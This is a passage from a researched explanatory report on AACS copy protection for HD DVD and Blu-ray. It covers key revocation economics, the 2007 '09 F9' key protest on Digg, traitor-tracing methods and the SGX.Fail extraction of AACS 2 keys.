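Several readers objected that neither side behaves as rationally as Felten assumed. Hobbyists attack copy protection for fun or out of anger, and a film company may keep using a system because its executives have committed themselves to it. The events of 2007 partly support this objection. The Doom9 members published keys almost as soon as they found them, although waiting for AACS LA's first revocation would have harmed the studios more. But SlySoft, which had a product to sell, timed its release much as the attacker in Felten's model would.

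A more serious problem is that the model ignores the trouble of using a broken system. In the model, a successful attack wipes out a disc's value for everyone, including customers who would never have tried to copy it, and the studios should keep nothing if C is zero. One reader pointed out that C was already zero for ordinary DVDs, since anyone could defeat CSS, but the studios evidently still thought CSS worth using. Many people will not bother to find a copying program, install it and keep it up to date. The law also makes copying more trouble, because studios can sue companies that sell such programs and threaten websites that publish keys.

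Publishing a key is also different from publishing a film, because a person who downloads a title key still needs the disc or a copy of its encrypted contents, and may well have bought the disc. Felten later wrote on Freedom to Tinker that publishing the processing key had "approximately zero impact on copyright infringement", because people had easier ways to get the same films. But one person with a key can decrypt a film and share it with thousands of people who have no key. In 2007 the size of the files discouraged this, but faster connections have since made it easier.

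Even the value that the studios are trying to preserve may be small. Felten noted that protection can reduce sales, since he and Halderman could not play their own discs on their computers because AACS did not accept the video cards. If protection costs a studio more in lost sales than it saves in piracy, its value is negative and the formula no longer applies.

These objections mostly concern money, and there are no sales figures here to test them, but the frequency of attacks is easier to check. By May 17, 2007, attackers had defeated four programs or devices, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *More DRM woes for Hollywood* (2007): two software players, the Xbox drive and the unidentified player behind SlySoft's new release. That is about one every five weeks over the 142 days since muslix64's announcement. With a twelve-week commercial lifetime, the formula gives the studios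 5/17, or 29%. The drive arguably should not count, since attackers obtained volume identifiers from it, not device keys. Leaving it out raises C to nearly seven weeks and the studios' share to about 36%.

Either figure is too favorable to AACS, because the model assumes that AACS LA can revoke a key as soon as the attacker uses it, when revocation actually took a hundred days. If attackers succeed every five weeks on average and keep working during the delay, there is only about a 6% chance that they will find no new key before the revocation takes effect.

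The delay also explains why Felten was wrong about reserve keys. When a reader suggested that attackers would stockpile them, Felten answered that the best strategy in his model rarely involved this, since an attacker would seldom find several keys in a short time. But a hundred days is long enough to find several, and SlySoft had a reserve key ready. In *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, posted to a cryptography mailing list, Markowitz (2007) asked what happens to the model "when C drops below 0". C is the average time between successes, so it cannot be negative. SlySoft was early because it had done the work before AACS LA's deadline.

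Princeton CITP guessed more specifically in April that attackers would extract keys from the updated software within about three weeks. This forecast is harder to judge. SlySoft's new version came 41 days after Corel's update, and BtCB's processing key came 47 days after it. But SlySoft's key apparently came from a different player, and BtCB did not say where the processing key came from. The attackers also had few new discs to test a key on before May 22, so they may have had a working key earlier but been unable to show it.

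Revocation limited how long each published key was useful, but it gave the studios almost no time in which new films were safe. The keys published in February could not open discs with the new MKB, so anyone relying on them needed another method. SlySoft's customers, like WinDVD's, only had to install an update.

### Later rounds

In autumn 2007 AACS LA revoked more keys with version 4 of the MKB, which appeared on the *Transformers* HD DVD and the *Spider-Man* Blu-rays. SlySoft had defeated it by October 30. The company claimed in its announcement, quoted in CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection*, that AACS LA had named it "public enemy number one".

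According to posts on SlySoft's forum and on Doom9, discs with version 7 came out on April 6, 2008, SlySoft's program could copy them five days later, and it could copy version 8 discs on the day of release. If a disc has a commercial lifetime of twelve weeks, five days of protection would preserve about 6% of the value of protecting it.

Version 9 appeared around September 3, 2008, and its processing key did not become public until the following March. If nobody had been able to open the discs before then, the studios would have kept about 90%. But March is only when the key was published, and a commercial program may have been able to open the discs much sooner. The longer gap could mean that AACS LA's defences had improved, or only that the people finding keys had stopped publishing them.

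AACS LA continued to present revocation as a strength. During a 2012 review of American copyright rules, Bruce Turnbull wrote on its behalf that AACS had resisted easy hacks partly because it could revoke compromised keys. This is fair in comparison with CSS, where a program written in 1999 could go on working indefinitely. AACS has forced the makers of copying programs to keep updating them, but copying could still be easy for a customer with an up-to-date program.

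On PCs, attackers and AACS LA have partly shifted their attention from device keys to host certificates, which player programs need to read a disc's volume identifier. Doom9 members have tracked AACS LA's lists of revoked certificates in *Public MKBs* (Eneri, 2016). In October 2016 a member called dizzier wrote that host keys were easy to extract, and that one he had posted some time earlier still worked with version 61 of the MKB. AACS LA had therefore not revoked this published key, although it could have done so on any new disc.

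AACS LA became more active in 2018. Between version 64, which a member called candela documented that March, and version 77 in June 2022, the lists gained 60 certificate numbers. Version 68 added 45 of them in March 2019, and candela asked whether anyone knew which device or copying program they belonged to. Most other updates revoked only one or two. AACS LA also skipped some version numbers, and at least two versions revoked no new hosts or drives. Candela suspected that AACS LA was trying to close a loophole involving Ultra HD discs, which use the newer AACS 2. Version numbers have since reached at least 82.

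These revocations have the same weakness as those of 2007. In *AACS Key Revocation*, a thread on the forum for the disc-copying program MakeMKV, a user described losing access after inserting a disc with version 66. Upgrading the program fixed the problem. Other people avoid certificates by looking up a disc's volume key in an online database. candela explained that this works for most Blu-ray discs, but not for those that also encrypt the data passing between the drive and the PC.

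There seems to be no public record of AACS LA revoking a set-top player. *Cracked High-Def DVD Keys Revoked* (Fox News, April 2007) reported that Toshiba's and Sony's stand-alone players were unaffected and that nobody had yet found a problem with their security. AACS LA could have revoked a player without announcing it, since an MKB shows which leaves AACS LA has excluded but not who made the players. The list of revoked drives, at least, did not change between versions 64 and 77.

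The licence lets AACS LA revoke one unit if its keys are unique, or a whole model or version if the keys are shared, according to Law Insider's *AACS Key Expiration Sample Clauses*. Revoking a single unit would spare all the other owners, but several of Halderman's readers pointed out that someone who had learned to extract the keys from one unit could buy another of the same model, which then cost a few hundred dollars, and do it again. AACS LA would have to keep revoking single units, months late each time, or revoke the whole model and shut out every customer who owned one.

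## Why did the attempt to suppress the AACS key spread it?

The processing key that arnezami published on February 11, 2007, became known by its first digits, 09 F9. For eleven weeks it attracted little attention outside copying forums and technology blogs. Then, in the first days of May, people responded to AACS LA's attempts to have it removed by printing it on T-shirts, singing it on YouTube and copying it onto a very large number of web pages.

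AACS LA's lawyers began sending threatening letters in mid-April, but hardly anyone noticed them for about two weeks, so the threats alone do not explain when the key spread. According to *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a New York Times report reprinted in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, the campaign became widely known only when news of it reached Digg, a site where users submitted links and voted on them. EDUCAUSE Review gives the same account.

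### What AACS LA demanded

One of the first letters, dated April 17, went to Google and concerned four February posts on its blogging service. The lawyers told Google to remove the key and any direct links to it from those posts and from any other site where Google had provided it, and not to provide it again. Google had a week to confirm that it had complied, according to the text in Blogs.Harvard's *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key* (2007).

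The lawyers relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law that forbids offering the public any technology, or part of one, whose main purpose is to get around the protection on copyrighted works. AACS LA treated the key as such a part. As EFF explained, AACS LA therefore did not need to claim copyright in the number, and it could cite federal rulings that posting DeCSS, a DVD copying program, broke the same law.

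The lawyers also disclosed most of the key in their letter. The web address of one of the four posts, which they listed, contained thirteen of the key's sixteen bytes. Chilling Effects, a website that collects legal threats, then published the letter. The three missing bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, few enough for a PC to test against a disc's MKB.

Web companies had good reason to comply. American law usually protects them from liability for a user's copyright infringement if they remove the material when the owner complains. EFF doubted that this protection covered circumvention tools, which some courts had treated separately from infringement. A company that left the key up might owe $200 to $2,500 for each "offer" of it, even if a user had posted it.

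### Digg on May 1

Digg had 25 employees and, by its own count, 16 million readers a month. The most popular links appeared on its front page.

The dispute reached Digg through Cory Doctorow, a writer for the blog Boing Boing. AACS LA had complained about the key on a blog he ran for a class. He took the material down, then linked to a page called "Spread This Number", which gave the key and explained why it mattered. On April 30 that page became popular on Digg, and Digg removed the link. A user named CJ Millisock copied the page and submitted it as "Spread This Number. Again". Search Engine Land's *Digg Gives In To User Revolt* reports that his version received 15,492 votes, apparently a record, before Digg removed it too and closed his account.

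Digg had received its own demand from AACS LA. Later accounts date the letter to May 1, but Digg did not publish it, so it is hard to tell which removals came after the letter. On the afternoon of May 1, Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, told users that the company had acted on a complaint from the key's owners and that "in order for Digg to survive, it must abide by the law."

Users responded by submitting the key faster than the staff could delete it. For a time, every story on the front page linked to the key. James Bertelson, an engineer in Washington state, made a page containing only a disguised version of the key, and nearly 5,000 people voted for it.

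At nine that evening, Pacific time, Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, published a post with the key as its title and promised that the company would stop deleting stories and comments that contained it. If Digg lost in court, he wrote, "at least we died trying." Adelson said the company was going against its lawyers' advice in order to stand by its users.

Felten thought Digg's motive had more to do with profit and market share than with principle. Adelson's two statements are consistent with this. In the afternoon he feared that a lawsuit would destroy the company, and by the evening an angry readership looked like the greater danger. Users supplied Digg's stories as well as its audience, so the company could not easily fight them. Felten also pointed out that Digg had few options, because its staff could not keep the key off the site without shutting it down. But Digg could have just stopped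 deleting posts. It also published the key under its founder's name, which its users had not forced it to do.

### How far the key spread

Press reports put the number of pages carrying the key at nearly 300,000 on the morning of May 2 and almost 700,000 by Friday, May 4. Both figures came from search engines, which estimate the number of matching pages instead of counting them. The estimate can change a great deal with how the query is typed, for example with or without spaces or quotation marks.

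Other searches on May 2 gave much lower figures. Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) reported 57,200 pages on Google, up from the 32,000 that Boing Boing had found earlier that day. *The HD-DVD key fiasco* (Metzger, 2007) reported about 50,000 results that afternoon for the first five bytes alone, which should have matched at least as many pages as the full key. The figures published for that one day differ by a factor of about nine. They also include duplicates and news reports, and they miss pictures and recordings. They are good evidence that the key spread quickly, but not of how many people published it.

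The first T-shirt was on sale by April 30. On May 1 Keith Burgun, a 24-year-old musician, improvised a song whose only words were the key, and people played it more than 45,000 times on YouTube within days. The same day John Marcotte, an editor at the website Badmouth, designed the Free Speech Flag. Web designers write a colour as three bytes, one each for red, green and blue, so he could encode fifteen of the key's sixteen bytes as five coloured stripes. He printed the last byte in a corner.

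One copy of the key stayed in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for about 17 years. To help developers find bugs, the kernel can put a known number just before and just after each block of memory. Faulty code that writes past the edge of a block changes the number, so the error can be detected. On May 8, 2007, *Increase slab redzone to 64bits* (Woodhouse, 2007) lengthened these markers from 32 to 64 bits to fix a technical problem. The kernel needed two numbers, one for blocks in use and one for free blocks, and together they made up the 128 bits of 09 F9. *slab* (Zhou, 2024) deleted them because the kernel no longer used them.

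### Can a number be illegal?

Many of the people who posted the key objected to the idea that a company could own a number. In *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*, on Freedom to Tinker, Felten wrote that this idea seemed deeply wrong to anyone trained in mathematics or computer science. A film or a song is a creative work, but AACS LA had chosen its keys by a method meant to make them unremarkable. It also had millions of other keys that it would not reveal, so nobody else could know which numbers were off limits. As an example, Felten's post included a large number that he said AACS LA might think it owned too.

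Someone doing ordinary arithmetic had almost no chance of breaking the law by accident. If AACS used a trillion secret numbers, the odds that a given 128-bit number was among them would be about 3 in 10²⁷.

The protesters' idea of an "illegal number" was older than AACS. Every computer file is a string of binary digits, which can be read as one very long number. In March 2001, after courts had restricted DeCSS, the programmer Phil Carmody found a prime number whose binary digits were a compressed copy of the program's source code. Mathematicians keep lists of large primes, and he hoped to find one interesting enough for them to publish for its own sake.

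But if the law could not restrict numbers, no digital file could be illegal, including a pirated film. A file's legality depends on what people use it for. A reader also pointed out, in the comments on Princeton CITP's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset*, that AACS LA claimed the key was a circumvention device, not that it owned the number. AACS LA's letter to Google supports this.

The protesters had a stronger argument about the key's length. On May 7 AACS LA said that it had asked websites to remove only circumvention tools, "including encryption keys", and not discussion or commentary. A website can usually delete a program such as DeCSS and keep the article about it. But a 32-character key fits into a headline or a sentence, so banning it also limits what people can write. People can still discuss the key without printing it, as Felten did, but users who saw Digg delete whole stories had little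 reason to believe that AACS LA's objection was so narrow.

Lawyers disagreed about how the law applied. In *Has Digg Dug a Legal Hole for Itself?* (2007), Ian Ballon thought the DeCSS case had settled the question and said Digg should have used the occasion to educate its users. Ben Riley was less sure that posting the key alone violated the law, since using it required additional software and technical knowledge. Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land, who is not a lawyer, did not think a number could be a device.

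Carter Wood of the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade group, announced that the group's blog had removed its "Digg It" link and would not promote Digg until the site's users attacked piracy as fervently as they attacked companies defending their property. Michael Avery, a lawyer for Toshiba, one of the companies behind AACS, found it odd that a company could end up worse off for standing up for its legal rights.

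### Why this key, and why then?

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer over an aerial picture of her house, part of an online survey of the Californian coast. Before the lawsuit, the picture had six downloads, two of them by her lawyers. In the month after the lawsuit became news, the site had more than 420,000 visits.

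*The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015), by Sue Curry Jansen and Brian Martin, describes how censors try to avoid public anger by hiding what they are doing, discrediting their targets, describing their actions in harmless terms, going through official channels or intimidating opponents. AACS LA went through official channels and made threats. Its letters caused little anger while few people knew about them, but Digg deleted stories in full view of the people who had just voted for them.

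In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's 2014 block of Instagram. Millions of users accustomed to the service obtained software to get around the block. The software also gave them access to sites the government had banned long before, including political material they had not previously sought. Hobbs and Roberts concluded that censorship can backfire when it suddenly removes something people already have. This only partly fits the spread of 09 F9. The key had been public for more than two months when the letters began, but the people who posted it were objecting to the deletions, and few of them had ever used or needed the key.

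Many of the people who posted the key already had a grievance. Felten wrote that much of the technology community despised the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Someone who wants to protest a law by breaking it will look for a case where the law seems absurd, the violation does no real harm and many others are doing the same. Posting the key met all three conditions. Some Digg users also suspected the company of protecting an advertiser. They said the group promoting HD DVD had sponsored a podcast connected with the site.

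Protest was easy because the key was short. A person could copy it by hand, fit it on a shirt or disguise it as a picture, and posting it took a few seconds. Although a short secret spreads faster, people also spread DeCSS, which was a whole program, in haiku and on T-shirts after the film studios sued in 2000.

The next processing key became public only three weeks after the revolt. It was just as short and more useful, but it went almost unnoticed for a week. Many of the same people were presumably still angry, but there was no public fight over its removal. 09 F9 had also received little attention between February and April. This rough comparison suggests that the visible attempt at suppression was essential to the spread of 09 F9, although the second key may also have drawn less attention because it was less novel.

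Legal threats do not always backfire online. ABA Journal's *Demand Letters Worsen Alleged Code Violation* reported that some people now regarded such a letter as practically an invitation to an online uprising. But people hear about the letters that fail, because a website that quietly deletes a page makes no news. Even in this case, AACS LA's chairman, Michael Ayers, said that several of the parties it had contacted were cooperating. The campaign might have remained obscure if Digg had ignored the story or AACS LA had never written to Digg.

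Even if the attempt to suppress the key had not spread it, it would probably still have failed to make the key secret again. Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) that any method that could stop people from sharing the key should work even better against pirated films, because each film was more than a gigabyte, over 60 million times the size of the key. AACS LA could not stop people from sharing the films. He guessed that it had expected a few demand letters to be enough, then kept sending them because stopping would have meant admitting defeat.

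### What the defiance did not do

On April 16, the day before the letter to Google, AACS LA announced that it was revoking the old keys. Healey (2007), in *AACS Diggs a hole*, asked why it would pick a public fight over a key that was about to stop working on new discs. Ayers told him that AACS LA wanted to prevent more films from being copied before the change, and to show that it would not ignore attacks on its system.

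The first reason made some sense. Revocation could not protect discs already on sale, so the only way to protect them was to remove the key from the web. But this would have worked only if the key had still been hard to find. *HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play* (2007) called the affair old news and reported that a post its author had written about the key months earlier was now Google's first result for "HD-DVD Processing Key".

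The revolt probably led to little copying by itself. Most people who saw the number had no program that could use it, and Riley said he would have no idea how to use it. James McQuivey, an analyst at Forrester Research, agreed that few people would use the key, but warned that a single decrypted copy on a file-sharing network was enough to do the damage the studios feared. Healey noted that such copies were already available before the revolt.

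The protesters faced little practical risk, however strong AACS LA's legal case may have been. Damages for 300,000 pages, at the minimum of $200 each, would in theory come to $60 million, but AACS LA would have had to find and sue the people responsible. In *Studios Face Tough Battle Protecting Hi-Def DVDs* (2007), the lawyer Richard Neff advised AACS LA to come up with a new code instead of "filing 250,000 lawsuits" against people with no money. There seems to be no record of AACS LA suing anyone for posting 09 F9.

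AACS LA had already done what Neff suggested. The revolt did not delay the new discs, and 09 F9 could not open them no matter how many people knew the key.

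## How can an authority tell which player leaked its keys?

AACS LA could replace 09 F9 without knowing which player it came from, but it had to identify that player to shut out the person who had extracted the key. This search is called traitor tracing, and a "traitor" is a player whose keys a pirate is using.

A published set of device keys identifies the player it came from, because AACS LA knows which keys it issued to each player. A processing key only narrows the search to the players in its group, which helps more when the group is small. In the eight-player tree, for example, a leaked key for (7, 15) could only have come from player 14, the only player in that group.

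*Traitors Collaborating in Public*, a 2009 paper, describes a form of piracy in which many owners could each publish part of their player's keys, keeping back whatever would identify the player. Anyone can then build a decryption program from the published parts. Because contributors stay anonymous, far more people might take part than earlier designers had assumed.

Every player normally gets the same title key and the same picture from a disc, so a leaked key or decrypted film can't be traced to the player it came from. To make a film traceable, the studio has to mark it before selling it.

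### Testing a pirate's program

Suppose a pirate distributes a copying program with one player's device keys hidden inside. AACS LA can trace the keys without taking the program apart. It makes a test MKB that works for only half of the suspected players and checks whether the program can decrypt it. If the program can, the keys came from that half; otherwise, they came from the other half. Jin and Lotspiech (2007), in *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, call this a forensic MKB. AACS LA uses it only in the laboratory, so no customer's player stops working.

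Each test halves the number of suspects, so a search that starts with a million players leaves 500,000 after one test, about 1,000 after ten and one after twenty. Searching N players takes about log₂N tests, or 31 for all 2³¹ player numbers.

The tree doesn't always allow an even split. The group (3, 15), for example, contains three players. Naor and colleagues showed that the larger part never has more than two-thirds of the players, so narrowing a million suspects to one would take at most 35 tests.

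A program may also contain keys from several players and use them to confuse the tests. One reader of Freedom to Tinker suggested that it could be written to decrypt an MKB only if all its keys worked, and another that it could respond at random when some of them failed.

Naor and colleagues' method can deal with both tricks. Suppose the program decrypts an MKB of m entries with probability p. AACS LA replaces the entries with random data, one after another, and measures how often the program still succeeds. The program cannot succeed once all m entries are random, so at least one replacement must have lowered its success rate by p/m or more. The group for that entry contains a traitor, because distinguishing the real entry from random data requires the keys of a player in that group.

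AACS LA then splits this group in two and repeats the procedure until it has either a player to revoke or an MKB that works for honest players but not for the pirate's program. Such an MKB is enough to protect new discs, even if AACS LA never learns whose keys the program contains. If the program contains keys from t of N players, the search takes about t·log₂(N/t) rounds, or roughly 166 for ten players among a million.

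The method assumes that the program cannot remember earlier tests or lock itself when it detects one. This assumption is reasonable for software because AACS LA can restore the program to its original state before each test.

### Testing a service that hides its keys

A pirate can instead keep the device keys on a server. Users upload the MKB and other header data from a disc, and the server sends back the title key. Halderman explained on Freedom to Tinker that AACS LA could trace such a service by posing as a user and uploading test MKBs, without manufacturing any discs.

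But AACS LA cannot reset someone else's server, and the operator can try to recognise the tests. Readers suggested that the operator answer only after several independent users had sent the same header, or return a stored title key for repeat requests about a film. The best suggestion was to ignore any MKB whose list of revoked players did not match that of a disc on sale. AACS LA could not easily avoid this check, because putting a test MKB on a real disc would shut out half of its customers.

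Halderman thought AACS LA could defeat a service open to the public, but that an operator could protect the service by limiting who used it. One reader objected that even a public service would be much harder to trace than a program, since Naor and colleagues' proof does not cover a server with a memory and access to real discs. The objection seems right, at least for an operator who checks every MKB.

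### Marking the film

AACS has a second set of secrets, called sequence keys, for tracing decrypted films. The studio records several slightly different versions of a few short scenes and encrypts each version with a different key. Each player can decrypt only one version of each scene, so the combination of versions in a pirated copy depends on which player decrypted it.

In an example from Jin and Lotspiech, who worked at IBM, the studio chooses 15 points in a film and records 16 versions of a two-second clip at each. The 15 extra versions at each point add a total of 450 seconds of video, about 6% of a two-hour film, which is within the studios' limit of 10%.

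These clips could be combined in 16¹⁵ ways, but the scheme uses only 256 combinations, any two of which differ at 14 or more of the 15 points. One pirated film therefore narrows the suspects to about one player in 256. To narrow them further, AACS LA groups the players differently for each film. Each player stores 255 sequence keys, one for each film in a series, and no two players share more than three of these keys.

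The example allows for 256⁴ players, or about 4.3 billion. If a pirate copies several films with the same player, the first film narrows the search to about 16.8 million possible players, the second to 65,536, the third to 256 and the fourth to one.

Sequence keys can also expose people who publish keys or run a decryption service. To decrypt a marked disc, their users need keys for the alternative scenes as well as the title key. As Felten explained on Freedom to Tinker, AACS LA could use those keys to work out which player they came from.

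### When pirates pool their players

Pirates with several players can copy some films with one and some with another, but they can only produce versions that at least one of their players can decrypt. AACS LA can therefore look for the player that matches the most pirated films.

Suppose pirates use t players to copy all 255 films. At least one of those players must have supplied 255/t films or more. An innocent player has at most three keys in common with each of the t players, so it can match at most 3t films. AACS LA can be sure that the best match is guilty if

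255/t > 3t, or t² < 85.

This holds for up to nine players. If there are ten, each might match only 25 or 26 films, while an innocent player could match 30 by chance. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* (2009), give the same limit and report the designers' estimate that AACS LA could trace nine players after 56 films. They also note that pirates with only four players could mix scenes within a single film and make its version hard to identify.

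Once AACS LA has traced a leak to a player, it must revoke that player's sequence keys as well as its device keys. Otherwise pirates could combine the old sequence keys with device keys from another player, and their copies would still point to the revoked player.

Revoking sequence keys can shut out innocent players, because many players share each key. If each of 85 revoked players shared a different set of three keys with an innocent player, with no overlap between sets, all 255 of the innocent player's keys would be revoked. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu therefore put the limit at 85 revoked players.

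That is a worst case, and Jin and Lotspiech calculated the risk for players that pirates choose at random. With m possible keys for each film, r revoked players and c films' keys in use on a disc, the chance of shutting out a given innocent player is

(1 − (1 − 1/m)ʳ)ᶜ.

AACS LA can make about 2,500 revocations with 4,096 possible keys for each film, 18 films' keys in use and a risk of one in a million. But Jin and Lotspiech put the limit at 32 if all the revoked players are the same model, because players of one model share a much smaller set of keys. Tracing also becomes less precise as revocations accumulate, because AACS LA has to divide the 256 versions of a film among more sets of keys.

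### Why did early discs not use sequence keys?

In early 2007 Felten had not seen or heard of any disc that used sequence keys, although AACS LA required every player to support them. He called this "a mystery to us" on Freedom to Tinker.

One reader questioned the need for tracing when all the hackers were using the same two software players. Another thought AACS LA had knowingly allowed insecure software players to get the new formats to market, and would start tracing once cheap stand-alone players were available. A third suspected that the organisations involved had not yet decided who would do the tracing or what would happen after they found a culprit.

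The first explanation fits the early leaks well, since the hobbyists discussed WinDVD and PowerDVD in public, but not SlySoft's reserve key, whose source the company kept to itself.

### Making a few players last for years

Even perfect tracing can be too slow. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's *Pirate Evolution* (2007) describes a pirate who releases a program containing just one processing key. When AACS LA tests the program, it learns only which group of players the key belongs to. It splits that group on new discs, so the program can't decrypt them. The pirate then uses the same player's device keys to compute the processing key for one of the smaller groups, and releases another program.

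Suppose a pirate has the device keys of players 13 and 14 in the eight-player tree. The table shows which group's processing key each new program uses.

| Program | Player 14's keys first | Player 13's keys first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 15) | (1, 15) |
| 2 | (3, 15) | (3, 15) |
| 3 | (7, 15), which exposes player 14 | (3, 7) |
| 4 | (1, 7) | (6, 12), which exposes player 13 |
| 5 | (3, 7) | (7, 15), which exposes player 14 |
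| 6 | (6, 12), which exposes player 13 | none |

The order matters because of how AACS LA keeps the MKB short. After revoking player 14, it can serve players 8 to 13 with the single group (1, 7). That puts player 13 back in a large group, so the pirate can work down the tree again. If AACS LA revokes player 13 first, player 14 is left alone in (7, 15), which is enough for only one more program. A pirate who put all of one player's keys into each program would get only two programs from the two players.

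Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu proved that, in a system with N players, the keys from t players can produce up to t·log₂N programs if t is at most log₂N and the players are in suitable places in the tree. With 2³¹ players, the keys from one player can produce up to 31 programs and the keys from ten can produce up to 310.

These figures assume that one group covers the whole tree at the start. If each disc starts with 256 groups, the limit falls to 23 programs per player. By the same reasoning, the 512 separate trees in AACS lower it to about 22. AACS LA needed a hundred days to replace the keys in 2007. At that rate, one player could supply a pirate with working programs for six years, and ten players for sixty. A real pirate would probably do less well, because a shop buyer cannot choose the players' places in the tree.

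A scheme with a separate key and MKB entry for every player would be immune to pirate evolution, since each key would identify a single player. But as the 34 GB calculation showed, its MKB would not fit on a disc. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu accepted that an authority might reasonably tolerate some pirate evolution to keep its system efficient.

Jin and Lotspiech proposed a defence in 2009 that reduces how long a pirate can keep going but makes the MKB longer. *Defending against the pirate evolution attack* (Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu, 2010) analyses the defence more fully and reports that AACS uses it.

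If AACS LA responded to each leaked key by splitting the group into 16 parts instead of two, it would move four levels down the tree at a time instead of one. A player that could supply keys for 22 programs would then supply them for only about six. But each response would add up to 15 entries to the MKB instead of one.

Longer MKBs weaken the main argument for subset difference, that it needed far fewer entries than the simpler method of giving each complete branch its own key. *On the Effects of Pirate Evolution on the Design of Digital Content Distribution Systems* (Kiayias, 2011) compared the two methods after adding a defence against pirate evolution to both, and found that subset difference could be the worse choice in many realistic settings.

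AACS LA could in principle use the simpler method without replacing anyone's player, because the existing device keys give access to a processing key for each complete branch. The group (3, 7), for example, is the complete branch below node 6.

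## Did moving the keys into secure hardware protect them?

In 2007, hobbyists found AACS keys in the memory of their own PCs, where a player program has to put them. PC playback of Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format that came next, relied on a processor feature designed to hide part of the memory even from the PC's owner.

For several years almost nothing about the new system leaked. But the keys were now only as safe as Intel's processors, and by late 2022 researchers had used a known processor flaw to obtain a working set of keys.

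### Enclaves and remote attestation

A protected enclave is an area of memory that the processor keeps separate from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), also encrypts the enclave's contents before they leave the processor for the memory chips. If a player handles its keys only inside an enclave, someone searching the rest of the memory won't find them.

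The keys still have to get into the enclave. A customer could look for them in the installation files if they came with the program, so the player company sends them over the internet. First it needs proof that a genuine enclave will receive them. This proof is called remote attestation. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, a 2024 conference paper better known as SGX.Fail, describe four main steps:

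1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code in the enclave.
2. A separate enclave, written by Intel, signs a report containing the fingerprint. It uses an attestation key, a secret that Intel's server issues to the processor.
3. The player company passes the report to Intel, which checks the signature and states whether the processor has the latest security fixes.
4. If the company accepts the answer, it sends the keys.

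Anyone who extracts an attestation key can sign a false report about any program, and the company cannot tell it from a true one.

Intel also designed these signatures to protect privacy. They show that a processor belongs to a certain group but need not reveal which processor signed. This makes it harder for a company to identify a processor whose key has leaked.

### One licensed player, then no new PCs

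AACS 2 arrived with Ultra HD Blu-ray in 2015. AACS LA had published the first AACS specification but kept this one secret. According to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, manufacturers had to sign strict confidentiality agreements. A PC could play the discs only with CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor with SGX.

AACS 2 was kept secret, like the CSS cipher, but did not share that cipher's weakness. Van Schaik and colleagues called it technically well designed and found that it closely resembled the first version of AACS. It used stronger cryptographic components and computed the media key differently, and version 2.1 used several media keys to improve traitor tracing. It kept the subset difference tree, and PowerDVD received 253 device keys, as players had under the first version.

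The largest change was in how a PC got its keys. Earlier software players came with device keys, but PowerDVD got them only after CyberLink's server had checked an attestation report.

Intel then removed SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. Brinkmann (2022), in *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs*, reported that newer PCs could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs as a result, because playback required SGX as well as AACS 2 and HDCP 2.2. Intel confirmed this on its support site. According to Defective by Design, a campaign against copy restrictions, the change became known when readers noticed it in an Intel technical document.

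Nobody had revoked anything, but people who replaced their old PCs could not play Ultra HD discs on the new ones. Intel's decision also left CyberLink dependent on a shrinking number of ageing PCs, many with known security flaws.

### What SGX.Fail obtained

Van Schaik and colleagues tested PowerDVD on a laptop processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a flaw published in 2018. They extracted the processor's attestation keys and used them to forge a report. CyberLink's server accepted it and sent genuine AACS 2 device keys and host certificates to software running outside any enclave.

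The researchers used these to play an unmodified Ultra HD disc in VLC, a free media player, on a Linux computer without SGX. They did not break the AACS 2 ciphers or find a mistake in the key tree. AACS LA could revoke the player number they had received, but others could obtain new keys in the same way as long as CyberLink trusted machines with known flaws.

CyberLink could have refused out-of-date machines. Intel's reply to an attestation request distinguishes them from fully trusted ones, but PowerDVD accepted both. The researchers' website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, explains that requiring SGX already excluded many PCs, and that also requiring the latest fixes would have left only a few.

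The fixes were hard to install. Intel usually fixes a flaw in SGX by writing new microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. An operating system can load this code, but on PCs like those running PowerDVD it does so too late during start-up to restore the machine's trusted status, so the update has to come through the BIOS, the start-up software supplied by the computer or motherboard manufacturer.

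Van Schaik and colleagues collected every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers. They identified about 173,000 microcode updates, of which some 5,300 were the first fix for a particular SGX flaw on a particular product. A typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to cover half of its products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. The true delays were probably longer, because the researchers counted only products that eventually received a fix, and owners then had to install it themselves. By comparison, Microsoft issued Windows updates for three of six SGX flaws within a week.

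Intel also gave owners time before it stopped trusting unpatched machines. It learned of one serious flaw in December 2021, and the flaw became public in August 2022. Intel planned to stop trusting affected machines by March 2023, seven months later. After the researchers reported their results, it moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for others.

This delay exposed the Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep transactions private. Every participating computer held the same secret in its SGX enclave, and all the network's decryption keys came from it. The researchers joined with a vulnerable machine, extracted the secret and could have decrypted every transaction since the network began. The network's developers stopped new machines from joining within days of the warning and later replaced the secret. Neither step could protect earlier transactions, just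 as revoking AACS keys could not protect discs already sold.

CyberLink was in a more difficult position. The researchers advised it to give small groups of customers different AACS keys and to use traitor tracing when a pirated 4K film appeared. But they expected PowerDVD to keep trusting unpatched machines, which would leave it vulnerable to nearly all known attacks on SGX.

### How much harder did extraction become?

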